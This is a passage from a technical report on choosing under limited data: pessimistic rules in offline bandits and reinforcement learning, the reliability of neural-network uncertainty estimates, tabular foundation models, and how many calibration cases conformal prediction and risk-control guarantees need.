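| 100 | 1.25 | 99.4% | 1.65 |
| 1,000 | 1.62 | nearly 100% | 1.95 |

The penalty grows slowly with the number of options. In *On the Optimality of Batch Policy Optimization Algorithms*, Xiao, Wu and colleagues (2021) use the formula √(2 log(k/δ)/n) for k options with n observations each and a total error probability of δ. Going from ten options to a thousand raises the penalty by about half in the table. The paper also proves that some such growth is unavoidable when many options have similar numbers of observations.

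The count must include every option that could have been chosen based on the data, even those nobody looked at individually. This matters most when choosing a policy, a rule for what to do in each situation, because there are usually an enormous number of possible policies.

### Tests on a grid and on simple video games

Buckman and colleagues tested pessimism on a simulated grid of 8 by 8 squares. On each square, an agent tries to move up, down, left or right, goes in a random direction 20% of the time, and receives a reward of 0 or 1. Assigning one move to each square can be done in 4⁶⁴ ways, or about 3 × 10³⁸. The learner had only a fixed record of past steps and could not try anything new, a setting known as offline reinforcement learning. They compared four methods:

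- Imitation copies the recorded moves in the proportions in which they occur.
- The naive method treats the record as an exact picture of the grid and computes the best policy for it.
- The uncertainty-aware method does the same but subtracts a penalty that is larger for moves with fewer records.
- The proximal method penalises any departure from the recorded behaviour, whether or not there is plenty of data on the alternative.

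In the first experiment, the record held 2,000 steps, and the recorded behaviour ranged from random to optimal. The results, averaged over 1,000 trials, fitted the theory. Imitation did well only when the recorded behaviour was good. The naive method did badly when the record came from a nearly fixed routine, which leaves most moves untried, and improved when the behaviour was more random. The uncertainty-aware method did best overall. In the second experiment, half of the recorded moves were random, and the record grew from 1 step to 200,000. As it grew, the naive and uncertainty-aware methods approached the best possible policy, but the proximal method did not, because its penalty stays the same however much data there is.

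They then trained neural networks on 500,000 recorded steps from each of four games in MinAtar, a set of simplified Atari games. They used only the proximal form of pessimism because they knew of no sound way to compute a neural network's uncertainty. As on the grid, the naive method did well on varied data and badly on data from a near-optimal player, while imitation did better the closer the player was to optimal. The pessimistic method matched the near-optimal player and did somewhat better than the more random players. In Freeway, however, pessimism barely beat imitation, and the naive method was nearly optimal on data of intermediate randomness. Each result is an average of only three runs, so this evidence is weaker than the grid results.

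### When pessimism is no better

Xiao and colleagues questioned whether theory favours pessimism at all. They studied rules that choose the option with the highest value of

average + α/√n

where n is the option's number of observations. A negative α gives pessimism, zero gives the plain average, and a positive α gives optimism, which favours options with little data. They proved that all of these rules, for any α up to the size of the usual confidence margin, have a worst-case regret of at most 12 √(log(k/δ)/m), where m is the number of observations of the least-tested option and δ is a small number set by m and k. No other rule can do much better in the worst case.

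If option P has four observations and option Q is well known, an optimist who picks P loses when P is truly poor, and a pessimist who picks Q loses when P is truly excellent. Worst-case regret counts both mistakes equally.

The rules do perform differently on particular problems. Pessimism works well if at least one good option has plenty of data. Optimism works well if there is a good option and every worse option has plenty of data, so that none of the worse options looks much better than it is. Xiao and colleagues confirmed this in simulations with 100 options. Pessimism had the lowest regret when the data were concentrated on the best option or the tenth best. Optimism had the lowest regret when the best option, or the ten best, had little data and the rest of the data were spread evenly over the other options.

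They then asked which situation is more common. With two options, each of the two rules was best on half of the problems. For larger numbers of options, they drew the true values at random and gave a random half or quarter of the options plenty of data. The share of problems on which pessimism beat both other rules quickly approached 100% as the number of options grew. This result depends on the well-tested options being a random selection. Pessimism should do even better if past decision makers tended to choose good options, but worse if they had neglected a promising new treatment.

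Xiao and colleagues also proved that any rule that does well on one problem will do far worse than some other reasonable rule on another. To compare the rules, they divided the regret on each problem by the difficulty of estimating the best option's value if it were already known which option was best. By this measure, pessimism is nearly optimal, while optimism and the plain average can do arbitrarily badly. But a large regret counts for less under this measure when the best option has little data, which is where pessimism does worst. The measure describes the problems that suit pessimism, but it doesn't prove that a decision maker will face them.

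Sentenac, Lee and Szepesvari (2025), in *Balancing optimism and pessimism in offline-to-online learning*, explain that *Bridging Offline Reinforcement Learning and Imitation Learning* found pessimism to be optimal because it fixed in advance how well the data cover the best option and then took the worst case, whereas Xiao and colleagues did not. Sentenac and colleagues add that pessimism protects against doing worse than the policy that produced the data, which is often the one already in use. Optimism is worthwhile over a long period, because a learner that can keep learning will find out whether the untested option is good, but over a short period it wastes the few available tries on untested options.

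Petrik, Tennenholtz and Ghavamzadeh (2023), in *Bayesian Regret Minimization in Offline Bandits*, object that penalising uncertainty can increase regret, because an uncertain option may also turn out to be very good. They treat the true values as random and the data as fixed, and minimise an upper bound on regret that holds with high probability. Their objection is right for someone who minds a missed gain as much as a loss. It has less force for someone like the engineer deciding whether to approve a part, who must avoid a disaster and can accept a smaller gain.

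### Pessimism about values and about policies

Pessimism can also go wrong when a learner applies it to the wrong quantity. Liu, Snyder and Wei (2026), in *On the Complexity of Offline Reinforcement Learning with Q\*-Approximation and Partial Coverage*, compare two ways of using the set of possibilities that the data have not ruled out. In the value-centric form, the learner finds the possibility in which the best achievable value is lowest, then acts as if it were true. In the policy-centric form, the learner uses the max-min rule to choose the policy whose worst case is best.

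Their example has two actions and two possible worlds:

| | Action x | Action y |
|---|---|---|
| World 1 | 1 | 0 |
| World 2 | 0.49 | 0.51 |
| Worst case | 0.49 | 0 |

The best achievable value is 1 in World 1 and 0.51 in World 2. The value-centric learner therefore assumes World 2 and chooses y, which yields 0 if World 1 is true, a regret of 1. The policy-centric learner compares the worst case of each option and chooses x, which has a regret of 0 in World 1 and 0.02 in World 2.

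The value-centric form is common because some methods estimate, for each possible world, only the value of the best policy there. The learner generally doesn't know the value of other policies in that world, so it can't directly work out every policy's worst case. Liu and colleagues designed a method that starts from the same estimates and chooses the policy with the smallest worst-case regret, after discounting worlds that fit the estimates poorly. In a second example, two risky actions are each worth 1 in one world and 0 in the other, and a safe action is worth 0.99 in both. Their method takes the safe action, while the value-centric learner takes a risky one and may get 0.

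This is not a reason to reject lower bounds on individual actions. In the table, the separate lower bounds are 0.49 for x and 0 for y, so the ordinary pessimistic rule also chooses x. Li and colleagues found that, when rewards depend linearly on known features, a generalisation of the action-by-action rule has a better guarantee than an established rule that bounds the whole policy with a differently shaped confidence set.

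## Can a learned model's own error bars be trusted when it has few examples?

A pessimistic decision maker needs to know how far each estimate could be above the true value. On the simulated grid, Buckman and colleagues worked this out by counting how often each move appeared in the record, but they knew of no sound way to do it for a neural network. Several popular methods attach error bars to a network's predictions, but with a few dozen examples, most of them produce intervals that are far too narrow.

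### How a neural network gets an error bar

A neural network computes its prediction from adjustable numbers known as weights, and training sets the weights to fit the examples. To get an error bar, developers usually give the network two outputs for each input x: a predicted average f̂(x) and a predicted noise variance σ̂²(x). Training then minimises the average over all examples of

(y − f̂(x))² / (2σ̂²(x)) + ½ log σ̂²(x)

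where y is the true outcome. The first term penalises errors that are large relative to the predicted noise, and the second stops the network from predicting huge noise everywhere.

A single such network estimates the noise but not how much its prediction could have differed. Three kinds of method also estimate this variation by producing many networks.

- **Deep ensembles** train several networks on the same examples, with different random starting weights and a different order of examples.
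- **Monte Carlo dropout** needs only one network. Dropout switches off a random share of the network's units, such as 20%, at each training step. Developers leave it on when predicting, run the same input through perhaps 50 times, and get a slightly different network each time.
- **Bayesian neural networks** start with a prior distribution over the weights and update it with the examples. The exact update is too hard to compute, so developers approximate it. Variational inference fits a simpler distribution to the weights, the Laplace approximation fits a normal curve around the best weights, and Hamiltonian Monte Carlo draws samples.

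The same formula then splits the variance of the prediction in all three cases:

total variance = average over networks of σ̂²(x) + variance over networks of f̂(x)

The first term is the aleatoric estimate and the second is the epistemic estimate.

Suppose the engineer trains five networks to predict the strength of a part from its recipe. For a new recipe, they predict averages of 960, 980, 1000, 1020 and 1040 MPa, and each predicts noise with a standard deviation of 125 MPa. The aleatoric variance is 125² = 15,625, and the epistemic variance is the variance of the five averages, 800. The total variance is 16,425, so the combined prediction is 1000 ± 128 MPa. Under a normal distribution, the part has a 0.96% chance of breaking below 700 MPa. At the earlier prices, approval pays when this chance is below 1%, so the engineer approves the part.

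Now suppose that all five networks put the average 150 MPa too high because they learned the same wrong trend from the few tests. Their predictions are as close together as before, so the error bar is still ± 128 MPa, but the true chance of a break is 11.5%.

### The error that the formula leaves out

Jiménez, Jürgens and Waegeman (2025), in *Position*, argue that this gap affects all the common methods. The expected error of a learned model comes from noise in the outcome, bias and variance. Bias is the distance between the truth and the average prediction over all the training sets and random starts that could have occurred. Variance is the scatter of the predictions around that average. The epistemic estimate covers some of the variance and none of the bias. Regularising a network, which is hard to avoid with few examples, adds to its bias.

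The formula can also count bias as noise. For any prediction f̂(x), the training loss is lowest when the predicted noise variance equals the average squared error at x:

σ̂²(x) = σ²(x) + (f(x) − f̂(x))²

Here f(x) is the true average and σ²(x) is the true noise variance. If the outcome has no noise and the prediction is off by 0.5, the best-fitting noise estimate has a standard deviation of 0.5. The user would mistake this prediction error for noise that more data cannot remove, although more data or a better model would remove it.

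Jiménez and colleagues demonstrated the problem with a simulated curve:

y = sin(1 / (5(x + 0.16)³)) + noise, where the noise has a standard deviation of x²

The curve has about seven and a half waves with little noise between 0 and 0.4, and is smooth but noisy above 0.4. Only about 18% of the examples fall below 0.4, so a training set of 100 has about 18 examples to cover all the waves. An ensemble of ten networks missed much of the pattern in that range. It estimated high noise where the true noise was close to zero, and its estimate of epistemic uncertainty was low where its predictions were wrong.

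To measure how much predictions really vary, researchers drew 20 new training sets and trained ten networks on each. They could do this only because they knew the formula that generated the data.

| Method | Epistemic variance, 100 examples | Epistemic variance, 500 examples | Average bias, 100 examples | Average bias, 500 examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retraining on new datasets | 0.041 | 0.013 | 0.084 | 0.044 |
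| Deep ensemble | 0.007 | 0.004 | 0.147 | 0.100 |
| Monte Carlo dropout | 0.009 | 0.008 | 0.190 | 0.119 |
| Variational inference | 0.079 | 0.009 | 0.127 | 0.097 |
| Hamiltonian Monte Carlo | 2.131 | 0.378 | 0.179 | 0.129 |
| Laplace approximation | 4.211 | 0.487 | 0.133 | 0.115 |

With 100 examples, the ensemble's epistemic variance was about a sixth of the variance from retraining. Its average bias was 0.147, which is about 0.022 when squared to match the units of variance. That is three times its epistemic variance. A pessimistic method that used the epistemic estimate as its penalty would therefore subtract very little where the prediction was most wrong.

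Jiménez and colleagues advise users to check bias separately on held-out cases and to treat epistemic estimates as lower bounds. The lower-bound advice fits ensembles and dropout, but in their table three other methods overestimated the variance found by retraining. With 100 examples, variational inference estimated about twice that variance, Hamiltonian Monte Carlo about 50 times and the Laplace approximation about 100 times. Jiménez and colleagues attribute such high Bayesian estimates to the networks' failure to learn the curve.

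### How much an ensemble misses

An ensemble's figure is lower than the figure from retraining because all its members learn from the same examples. The full variance of the average prediction splits again:

variance = average over datasets of (variance across random starts) + variance across datasets of (average over random starts)

An ensemble measures only the first term. Jain and Bates (2025) defend ensembles in *Deep Ensembles for Epistemic Uncertainty*, arguing that the first term is usually the larger one. They reweighted the training examples at random many times, trained an ensemble on each version, and measured both terms using entropy instead of variance. The second term, which ensembles miss, was 0.11 times as large as the first on CIFAR-10 (50,000 small photographs), 0.30 times on ImageNet (1.28 million photographs) and 0.37 times on 120,000 news articles.

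The ratio was highest, at 0.66, for a set of 900 images of skin lesions. By this measure, an ensemble misses about 40% of the epistemic uncertainty on the skin images and 10% on CIFAR-10. The defence is therefore weakest for small datasets. Jain and Bates also note that their theory holds only as the number of examples grows, and that it assumes the model can represent the truth, so it leaves out one source of bias.

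### Intervals from 50 examples

These experiments concern the split between the two kinds of uncertainty, but a user may care only whether the final interval is wide enough. Zhan, Hu and colleagues (2026) measured this directly in *Unstable Rankings in Bayesian Deep Learning Evaluation*. They compared six methods on five regression problems. One was simulated, and the other four concerned the energy efficiency of buildings, the strength of concrete, the motion of a robot arm (Kin8nm) and the drag on yacht hulls. For each problem they drew training sets of 30 to 500 examples, with 50 random draws at each size, and tested every trained model on the same held-out cases.

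The six methods were a single network with a noise output, dropout, an ensemble, Bayes by Backprop (a form of variational inference), SWAG, and conformal prediction. SWAG periodically records the network's weights late in training and fits a normal distribution to them. The table shows the share of test outcomes that fell inside 90% intervals after training on 50 examples.

| Method | Simulated | Energy | Concrete | Kin8nm | Yacht |
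|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single network | 0.0% | 0.1% | 0.1% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Dropout | 68.9% | 80.3% | 51.5% | 40.6% | 63.2% |
| Ensemble | 58.3% | 66.4% | 48.6% | 41.6% | 83.3% |
| Bayes by Backprop | 56.9% | 60.5% | 39.8% | 24.9% | 72.4% |
| SWAG | 89.3% | 91.1% | 84.0% | 87.3% | 91.3% |
| Conformal prediction | 92.8% | 95.4% | 93.4% | 92.7% | 91.0% |

The single network's intervals contained almost nothing because its noise estimate fell to nearly zero during training. A flexible network can pass almost exactly through 50 training points, so its errors on them are close to zero, and so is the noise variance that minimises the loss. On the simulated curve of Jiménez and colleagues, the network instead fitted its training points too loosely, so the noise estimate was too high. The same training loss can therefore make the interval too wide or too narrow.

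SWAG's coverage looks good, but its intervals on the simulated problem were about ten times as wide as the ensemble's, and Zhan and colleagues left out the 2% to 14% of training runs that failed. Conformal prediction, which the next section explains, used a fifth of the examples to set the width of its intervals and was the only method with coverage above 90% on all five problems.

More data did not always improve coverage. On the simulated problem, the ensemble's coverage was 56.2% with 500 examples, slightly lower than with 50. On the concrete problem, conformal prediction's coverage fell from 93.4% with 50 examples to 59.2% with 500. Its guarantee holds at any sample size if the calibration and test cases are statistically alike, so the drop suggests that they differed in the concrete data. The same difference may explain part of the other methods' shortfall on that problem. It can't explain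 the ensemble's low coverage on the simulated problem, where all the cases came from one formula.

The ranking of the methods was no more stable. Zhan and colleagues scored each predicted distribution on how narrow it was and how close to the true outcome, then estimated the probability that dropout scores better than an ensemble on average:

| Training examples | Simulated | Energy | Concrete | Kin8nm | Yacht |
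|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 1% | 98% | 91% | 99% | 13% |
| 50 | 100% | 100% | 84% | 100% | 1% |
| 100 | 100% | 94% | 83% | 100% | 0% |
| 200 | 100% | 2% | 45% | 100% | – |
| 500 | 100% | – | 95% | 100% | – |

The best method changed between 30 and 50 examples on the simulated problem and between 100 and 200 on the energy problem. The probabilities near 0% and 100% also overstate how reliably a method would win a single comparison. With 50 examples on the simulated problem, dropout would come out ahead in only 72% of new experiments. At the larger sizes, the 50 draws were far from independent, because two draws of 500 from the simulated pool of 840 share about 60% of their examples.

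### Testing one model and testing a method

Zhan and colleagues could redraw their training sets because they had hundreds or thousands of examples. A hospital with records of 50 patients has only one dataset. Luo and Barber (2024) proved in *The Limits of Assumption-free Tests for Algorithm Performance* that resampling those records would mostly fail to show which method works best.

Assessing a fitted model is different from assessing the algorithm that produced it. To assess the model, a hospital needs only cases that were not used in training. If the model gets 10 of 100 such cases wrong, its error rate is below about 16% with 95% confidence. The algorithm's quality is its average loss over all the training sets of size n that it could have received, and the hospital has seen only one of them.

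Luo and Barber consider any test meant to certify that this average loss is below a threshold τ. The tester may run the algorithm as often as they like, on real, resampled or simulated data, but may not reason from its code. The test must wrongly certify a bad algorithm with probability at most α, whatever the algorithm and the data. If the loss has no upper limit, the chance of certifying a good algorithm is also at most α, so the test is no better than a random guess. If the loss is bounded, the chance with N examples is at most

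α × (1 + (τ′ − R) / (R_max − τ′))^(N/n), where τ′ = τ(1 + (1/α − 1)/N)

R is the algorithm's true average loss, and R_max is the largest average loss any model could have.

Suppose the hospital wants to certify that a method's 90% intervals, computed from 50 patients, miss less than 10% of the time. The loss is 1 for a miss and 0 otherwise, so R_max is 1. Even if the intervals never miss, a test with α = 5% and 51 patients has at most about a 6% chance of certifying the method. An 80% chance requires about 1,300 patients. Luo and Barber also show that a simple test comes close to the limit. It splits the data into groups of n + 1, trains on n cases in each group and checks the interval for the remaining case.

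The limit is this strict because an algorithm could do well on every dataset the tester can build from the available examples and badly on others. It doesn't help to assume that the algorithm is stable, meaning that removing one example changes its output little, unless the fitted models are nearly identical from one training set to the next. Luo and Barber prove similar limits for comparing two algorithms. A user with 50 examples must therefore either assume something about the data or the method, or test the one model they intend to use instead of the method. Testing the model leaves fewer examples for training.

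### Ranking, deferral and data collection

Intervals that are too narrow can still be useful for ranking predictions by uncertainty. If every interval is half as wide as it should be, the order from most to least uncertain is still correct, and a hospital needs only that order to decide which scans to pass to a doctor. A limit on loss, however, depends on the width itself.

*probly* (Hofman, Damke and colleagues, 2026) tested many methods on three uses of uncertainty estimates. The first was deferral, in which the model declines to answer the cases it is least sure of. On ImageNet, few methods beat a single network's ordinary probabilities, though some that combine several networks did. The second was detecting images unlike any in the training data, where a deep ensemble was clearly better than a single network. The third was choosing which new cases to label, starting from 1,000 labelled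 examples. On CIFAR-10, ensembles did better than the other methods, mostly because averaging several networks gives better predictions. On two tabular datasets, most methods did no better than a single network trained on randomly chosen cases.

A method that does well at one of these tasks may do badly at another. *Evaluating Epistemic Uncertainty* (Paplhám, Waegeman and colleagues, 2026) used images with labels from about 50 people each to estimate how much of the error on each image a perfect model would avoid. It ranked fourteen methods by how well their epistemic estimates identified this avoidable error. This ranking had a rank correlation of 0.96 with the ranking for deferral, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation. The correlation was only 0.18 with the ranking for choosing labels, and no higher with the rankings for detecting unusual images.

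These results support using ensembles to decide which cases need a second look. They come from datasets of thousands to more than a million examples, so they are weaker evidence about a model trained on 50.

### Models trained in advance on other tables

The strongest recent results for small datasets come from tabular foundation models such as TabPFN. Developers train these networks in advance on a very large number of other tables. The user gives the network a whole table of examples and a new row, and it returns a distribution for the row's missing value without further training. The earlier tables provide information that a small table lacks, much as prior knowledge of the production line could replace some of the engineer's tests.

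*TabReliBench* (Zhao, Guo and colleagues, 2026) tested seven of these models on 81 regression datasets. Their 90% intervals contained close to 90% of the outcomes without any correction. XGBoost, a standard method based on decision trees, fell far short even though its intervals were the widest. Every model's coverage was lower in the part of each dataset where its intervals did worst, but the drop was small for the best three. A model's accuracy did not reliably indicate whether its intervals were right. Training tables had up to about 5,000 rows, so the benchmark does not specifically test scarce data.

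Smaller studies found similar results. *Uncertainty-Guided Model Selection for Tabular Foundation Models in Biomolecule Efficacy Prediction* (2025) used TabPFN to predict how well short RNA molecules silence genes, and found that the share of true values inside its prediction intervals closely matched the stated levels. *TabPFN beyond Tabular Data* (2026) tested the model on few-example tasks using features taken from images and other media. TabPFN ranked best on average on two measures of calibration, although simple logistic regression was slightly more accurate.

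*Subsurface schematisation from sparse CPT data using the tabular foundation model TabPFN* (2026) tested models on simulated soil cross-sections, where they had to fill the gaps between a few vertical soundings. TabPFN's 90% intervals contained 89.2% of the true values. Those from kriging, an older statistical method for interpolating between measured points, contained 90.8%. Intervals made by applying Monte Carlo dropout to an image-generating network contained 13.9%.

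TabPFN users have to assume that their table resembles the ones the developers trained it on, and a small table gives them little chance to check. In the nine test problems of *Conformal Prediction and Conditional Coverage for Tabular Foundation Models* (2026), TabPFN's own intervals contained between 88.2% and 94.5% of outcomes, depending on the problem, while intervals with a conformal correction contained about 95% in every problem. In the problem where TabPFN's own coverage was lowest, the corrected intervals were 36% to 49% longer than the originals.

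## How do held-out cases give a guaranteed bound, and how many are needed?

The conformal correction that widened TabPFN's intervals ranks the model's errors on calibration cases and requires no knowledge of how the model makes its predictions. The bound holds at its stated rate on average, even if the model is poor. But with few calibration cases, any single bound can hold much less often than stated.

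### Split conformal prediction

The most common version is split conformal prediction, which splits the data into a training part and a calibration part. *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates, 2024) introduces it with two-sided intervals, which are built by ranking errors by size, regardless of direction. A decision maker who fears only overestimates can instead rank errors by how far the prediction exceeds the true value.

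Suppose the engineer has a model that predicts a part's strength from its recipe, and 19 tested parts that played no role in training it. A lower bound with coverage 1 − α takes four steps:

1. For each of the n calibration parts, subtract the true strength from the predicted strength. A positive result is an overestimate.
2. Sort the n results from lowest to highest.
3. Compute the rank k = (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up to a whole number, and let q be the kth result in the sorted list.
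4. For a new part, subtract q from the predicted strength.

Suppose the five largest overestimates are 90, 115, 140, 185 and 260 MPa, and the model predicts 1000 MPa for a new part. For 90% coverage, the rank is 20 × 0.9 = 18, so q is 185 MPa and the lower bound is 815 MPa. For 95% coverage, the rank is 19, so q is 260 MPa and the bound is 740 MPa. The engineer can then apply the max-min rule, treating the part as only as strong as its bound.

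This version subtracts the same amount from every prediction. If the model also gives an error bar σ̂(x), the engineer can divide each overestimate by its error bar before ranking, and then subtract q × σ̂(x) from the new prediction. Multiplying by q corrects the size of the error bars but keeps their order. For a classifier, a common choice is to rank 1 minus the probability the model gave the true class. Angelopoulos and Bates (2021), in *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification*, stress that the guarantee holds for any such score, but how useful it is depends on the score. If the scores were random noise, the prediction sets would be random selections of labels, just large enough to reach the required coverage.

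### Why ranking gives a guarantee

The method assumes that the calibration cases and the new case are exchangeable, meaning that reordering them leaves their joint distribution unchanged (Calafiore, 2026, *Bridging Conformal Prediction and Scenario Optimization*). Independent draws from one source are exchangeable, and so are parts picked at random from one finite batch, even though each pick slightly changes what remains. Parts made before and after a change of supplier are generally not exchangeable.

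If the 19 calibration parts and the new part are exchangeable, the new part's overestimate is equally likely to have any rank from 1 to 20. The new part falls below the 95% bound only if its overestimate is the largest of the 20, which has a probability of 1 in 20. In general, the bound holds with probability at least k/(n + 1), which is never less than 1 − α. If no two overestimates can tie, the coverage exceeds 1 − α by at most 1/(n + 1).

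The bound holds even if the errors don't follow a bell curve or the model is poor. A poor model makes large overestimates, so q is large and the bound is low but valid. The argument fails if the engineer ranks errors on the training examples, because the model has already been fitted to them and q would be too small.

### The smallest usable calibration set

If the rank k is larger than n, the sorted list has no kth result. Snell and Griffiths (2025), in *Conformal Prediction as Bayesian Quadrature*, write the rule so that q is then infinite. The bound is still valid, but it tells the engineer nothing about the part's strength. A finite bound requires

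n ≥ 1/α − 1

which is 9 cases for 90% coverage and 19 for 95%. With 18 cases, a new part has a 1 in 19 chance of having the largest overestimate, or 5.3%, so even the largest calibration error is too small a margin for a 95% bound.

### What one calibration delivers

The guarantee averages over the choice of calibration cases as well as over new cases. An engineer who tests 19 parts, computes q and applies it to 10,000 more parts has only one calibration set. If those 19 parts happen to include no large overestimates, q will be too small, and the engineer will have used it for all 10,000 parts.

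The chance that a single calibration falls well short of its target can be calculated exactly. With 10 calibration cases and a 90% target, the rank is 11 × 0.9 = 9.9, which rounds up to 10, so q is the largest overestimate. The actual coverage is below 85% only if all ten overestimates came from the lowest 85% of the distribution, which has a probability of 0.85¹⁰, or about 20%. The guarantee still holds because it applies to the average coverage over many calibrations, which is 10/11, or about 91%.

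For other sizes, if the cases are independent and have no ties, the coverage of a single calibration follows a Beta distribution, a standard curve for quantities between 0 and 1, with parameters k and n + 1 − k. *Conformal Prediction via Transported Beta Laws* (2026) notes that the usual guarantee controls only the mean of this distribution, while the lower tail determines how often a bad calibration occurs. The table gives the results for a 90% target.

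| Calibration cases | Rank used | Average coverage | Chance that coverage is below 85% | Coverage that 95% of calibrations exceed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 | 90.9% | 20% | 74.1% |
| 50 | 46 | 90.2% | 11% | 82.6% |
| 100 | 91 | 90.1% | 5.5% | 84.8% |
| 200 | 181 | 90.0% | 1.5% | 86.4% |
| 1,000 | 901 | 90.0% | nearly 0% | 88.4% |

Angelopoulos and Bates recommend about 1,000 calibration cases for most purposes, because coverage is then typically between 88% and 92%.

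Kladny, Schölkopf and colleagues (2025), in *A Critical Perspective on Finite Sample Conformal Prediction Theory in Medical Applications*, checked the theory on images of colon tissue. They trained a classifier on 10,000 images to recognise nine tissue types. They then calibrated it for 90% coverage on many separate sets of 10, 50 or 200 images and measured the coverage of each calibration on other images. With 10 images, 19% of calibrations had coverage below 85%, close to the 20% that the formula predicts. With 50 images, the formula still predicts that 11% of calibrations will fall below 85%, and the shortfall disappeared only with 200 images.

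The usual guarantee would describe a clinic's results if staff recalibrated the model on fresh cases before each round of use. Kladny and colleagues consider this infeasible because clinics calibrate once or rarely, then use the model on many patients. They worry that clinicians who read that the guarantee holds for any sample size will rely on calibration sets that are too small.

### Being sure of one calibration

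To be 95% sure that a particular calibration has at least 95% coverage, the engineer can use the largest of n overestimates as q. Coverage is below 95% only if all n overestimates fall in the lowest 95% of the distribution. The probability of this is 0.95ⁿ, which first drops below 5% at 59 cases. The minimum specimen counts in the composites handbook come from the same calculation.

| Coverage | Cases needed for a finite bound that holds on average | Cases needed for 95% confidence in this calibration |
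|---|---|---|
| 90% | 9 | 29 |
| 95% | 19 | 59 |
| 99% | 99 | 299 |
| 99.9% | 999 | 2,995 |

With exactly 59 cases, the margin depends entirely on the largest error, which may be an outlier or come from a mislabelled case. With 93 or more, the second-largest error is enough to set the margin.

*Reliable Statistical Guarantees for Conformal Predictors with Small Datasets* (Sánchez-Domínguez, Lacasa and colleagues, 2025) generalises this by changing only the rank. The user sets a minimum coverage and a confidence level, and the method finds the lowest rank for which the Beta distribution gives at least that much confidence that the minimum is met. The intended use is aircraft design, where engineers may want a separate margin for each region of the surface but have few cases for some regions. In an example with 100 calibration cases and a 90% target, around 46% of ordinary calibrations have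 coverage below 90%, and around 10% have coverage below 86%. Raising the rank from 91 to 96 gives at least 95% confidence that coverage is 90% or more.

The drawback is a larger margin. The last column below shows how much the typical one-sided margin grows if the model's errors are normally distributed around zero.

| Calibration cases | Rank for 90% coverage on average | Rank for 90% coverage with 95% confidence | Increase in margin |
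|---|---|---|---|
| 29 | 27 | 29 | 49% |
| 50 | 46 | 49 | 39% |
| 100 | 91 | 96 | 29% |
| 200 | 181 | 188 | 18% |
| 1,000 | 901 | 916 | 7% |

Two-sided intervals grow less, by about 20% with 100 cases. The increase would be larger if the errors had a heavier tail than the normal curve. Sánchez-Domínguez and colleagues suggest lowering the minimum coverage or the confidence if the result is too wide to use. With 10 cases, for example, an engineer who wants 95% confidence can guarantee only 74% coverage.

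Gauthier, a researcher at the French institute Inria, describes a method that limits the size of the prediction set to what the user can act on, then computes the highest confidence that the set supports. If a doctor can order only three tests, for example, the set contains at most three diseases. In his illustration, lowering coverage from 99% to 98% shrinks the set from 15 diseases to about five.

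Guaranteeing several bounds at once takes more cases. By Calafiore's rule, the permitted shares of missed cases add up across bounds, and so do the chances of a bad calibration. To be 95% sure that 95% of parts meet both a strength bound and a stiffness bound, the engineer can require 97.5% coverage with 97.5% confidence for each. That takes 146 parts instead of the 59 needed for a single bound, but the rule doesn't assume that strength and stiffness are independent.

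Two rules with similar coverage can differ greatly in how often they decline to decide or give one confident wrong answer, as Zwart (2026) points out in *Conformal Tradeoffs*, which chooses the rank in a similar way for two-class classifiers. The paper therefore recommends measuring those rates on a separate audit set that plays no part in setting the thresholds. This is sound advice, but 60 labelled cases are hardly enough to split into training, calibration and audit sets.

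### Methods that avoid the split

Some methods use every example for both training and calibration. Full conformal prediction retrains the model with the new case included, once for each outcome the case might have. Jackknife+ trains one model per example, leaving that example out, and ranks the errors on the omitted examples. With 50 examples, each model learns from 49, instead of perhaps 25 if the rest were held out for calibration.

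*Training-Conditional Coverage Bounds for Uniformly Stable Learning Algorithms* (2024) reports an earlier proof that neither method can guarantee coverage for a particular dataset without further assumptions, such as that removing one example barely changes the model. Both guarantee coverage on average, though the standard guarantee for jackknife+ is only 80% when the target is 90%. Someone with very little data must therefore choose between a better model and a stronger guarantee.

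### From coverage to losses

Coverage counts every miss equally, whether a part is 1 MPa or 200 MPa weaker than its bound. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2022), in *Conformal Risk Control*, extended the ranking argument to the average loss. Their method needs a setting λ that makes the system more cautious as it rises, and a loss that never increases with λ and never exceeds a known maximum B. It picks the smallest λ for which

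(total loss on the n calibration cases + B) / (n + 1) ≤ α

where α is now the highest acceptable average loss. The rule assumes that the new case will have the worst possible loss.

To prove the bound, suppose the engineer already knew the new case's loss at every λ and picked the smallest λ at which all n + 1 cases average at most α. By exchangeability, the new case is equally likely to be any of the n + 1, so its expected loss is at most α. The real rule replaces the unknown loss with B, which is at least as large. It therefore picks an equal or higher λ, so the new case's loss is equal or lower.

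At the engineer's prices, an approved part that breaks costs 99 thousand dollars. Suppose the engineer approves a part only if its predicted strength exceeds 700 MPa by at least λ, and accepts an average loss from breaks of 1 thousand dollars per part considered. If no approved part in the calibration set would have broken, the rule requires 99/(n + 1) ≤ 1, so the set must contain at least 98 parts. If one would have broken, it must contain at least 197. With fewer than 98 parts, the rule approves nothing.

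Angelopoulos and colleagues tested the method on images of gut polyps, where the loss is the share of a polyp's pixels that the system fails to mark. They calibrated on 1,000 images with a limit of 10%. Over 1,000 random splits of the data, the average loss was 9.87%, with a standard deviation of 1.14 percentage points. The limit held on average, but many individual calibrations exceeded it slightly.

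### Guarantees on loss with stated confidence

Risk-controlling prediction sets apply the idea of choosing a rank with stated confidence to losses. In *Distribution-Free, Risk-Controlling Prediction Sets*, Bates, Angelopoulos and colleagues (2021) require the calibrated system's true average loss to be at most α with probability at least 1 − δ over the choice of calibration cases. They compute an upper confidence bound on the average loss for each λ, then choose the smallest λ such that the bound is below α there and at every larger λ. In their brain-scan example, leaving a stroke out of the prediction set gives a loss of 100, while leaving out a normal result gives a loss of 0.1.

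The choice of confidence bound matters a great deal with little data. The simplest one, from Hoeffding's inequality, is

average calibration loss + √(log(1/δ) / 2n)

for losses between 0 and 1. Suppose the calibration cases show no loss at all, and both α and δ are 5%. The simple bound then needs 600 cases, while a tighter version of the same inequality needs 59. Bates and colleagues include the simple bound only as an illustration. They recommend a bound that also adapts to how much the losses vary, or an exact binomial calculation if every loss is either 0 or 1. At the engineer's prices, an exact calculation needs 296 parts with no approved part breaking, compared with 98 for the guarantee on average.

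Both methods fail if more caution can increase the loss. An example is the share of approved parts that break. A stricter threshold never approves more weak parts, but it may reject so many sound ones that the share of weak parts rises. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2021), in *Learn then Test*, handle such cases by testing each candidate setting separately:

1. List the candidate settings before looking at the calibration data.
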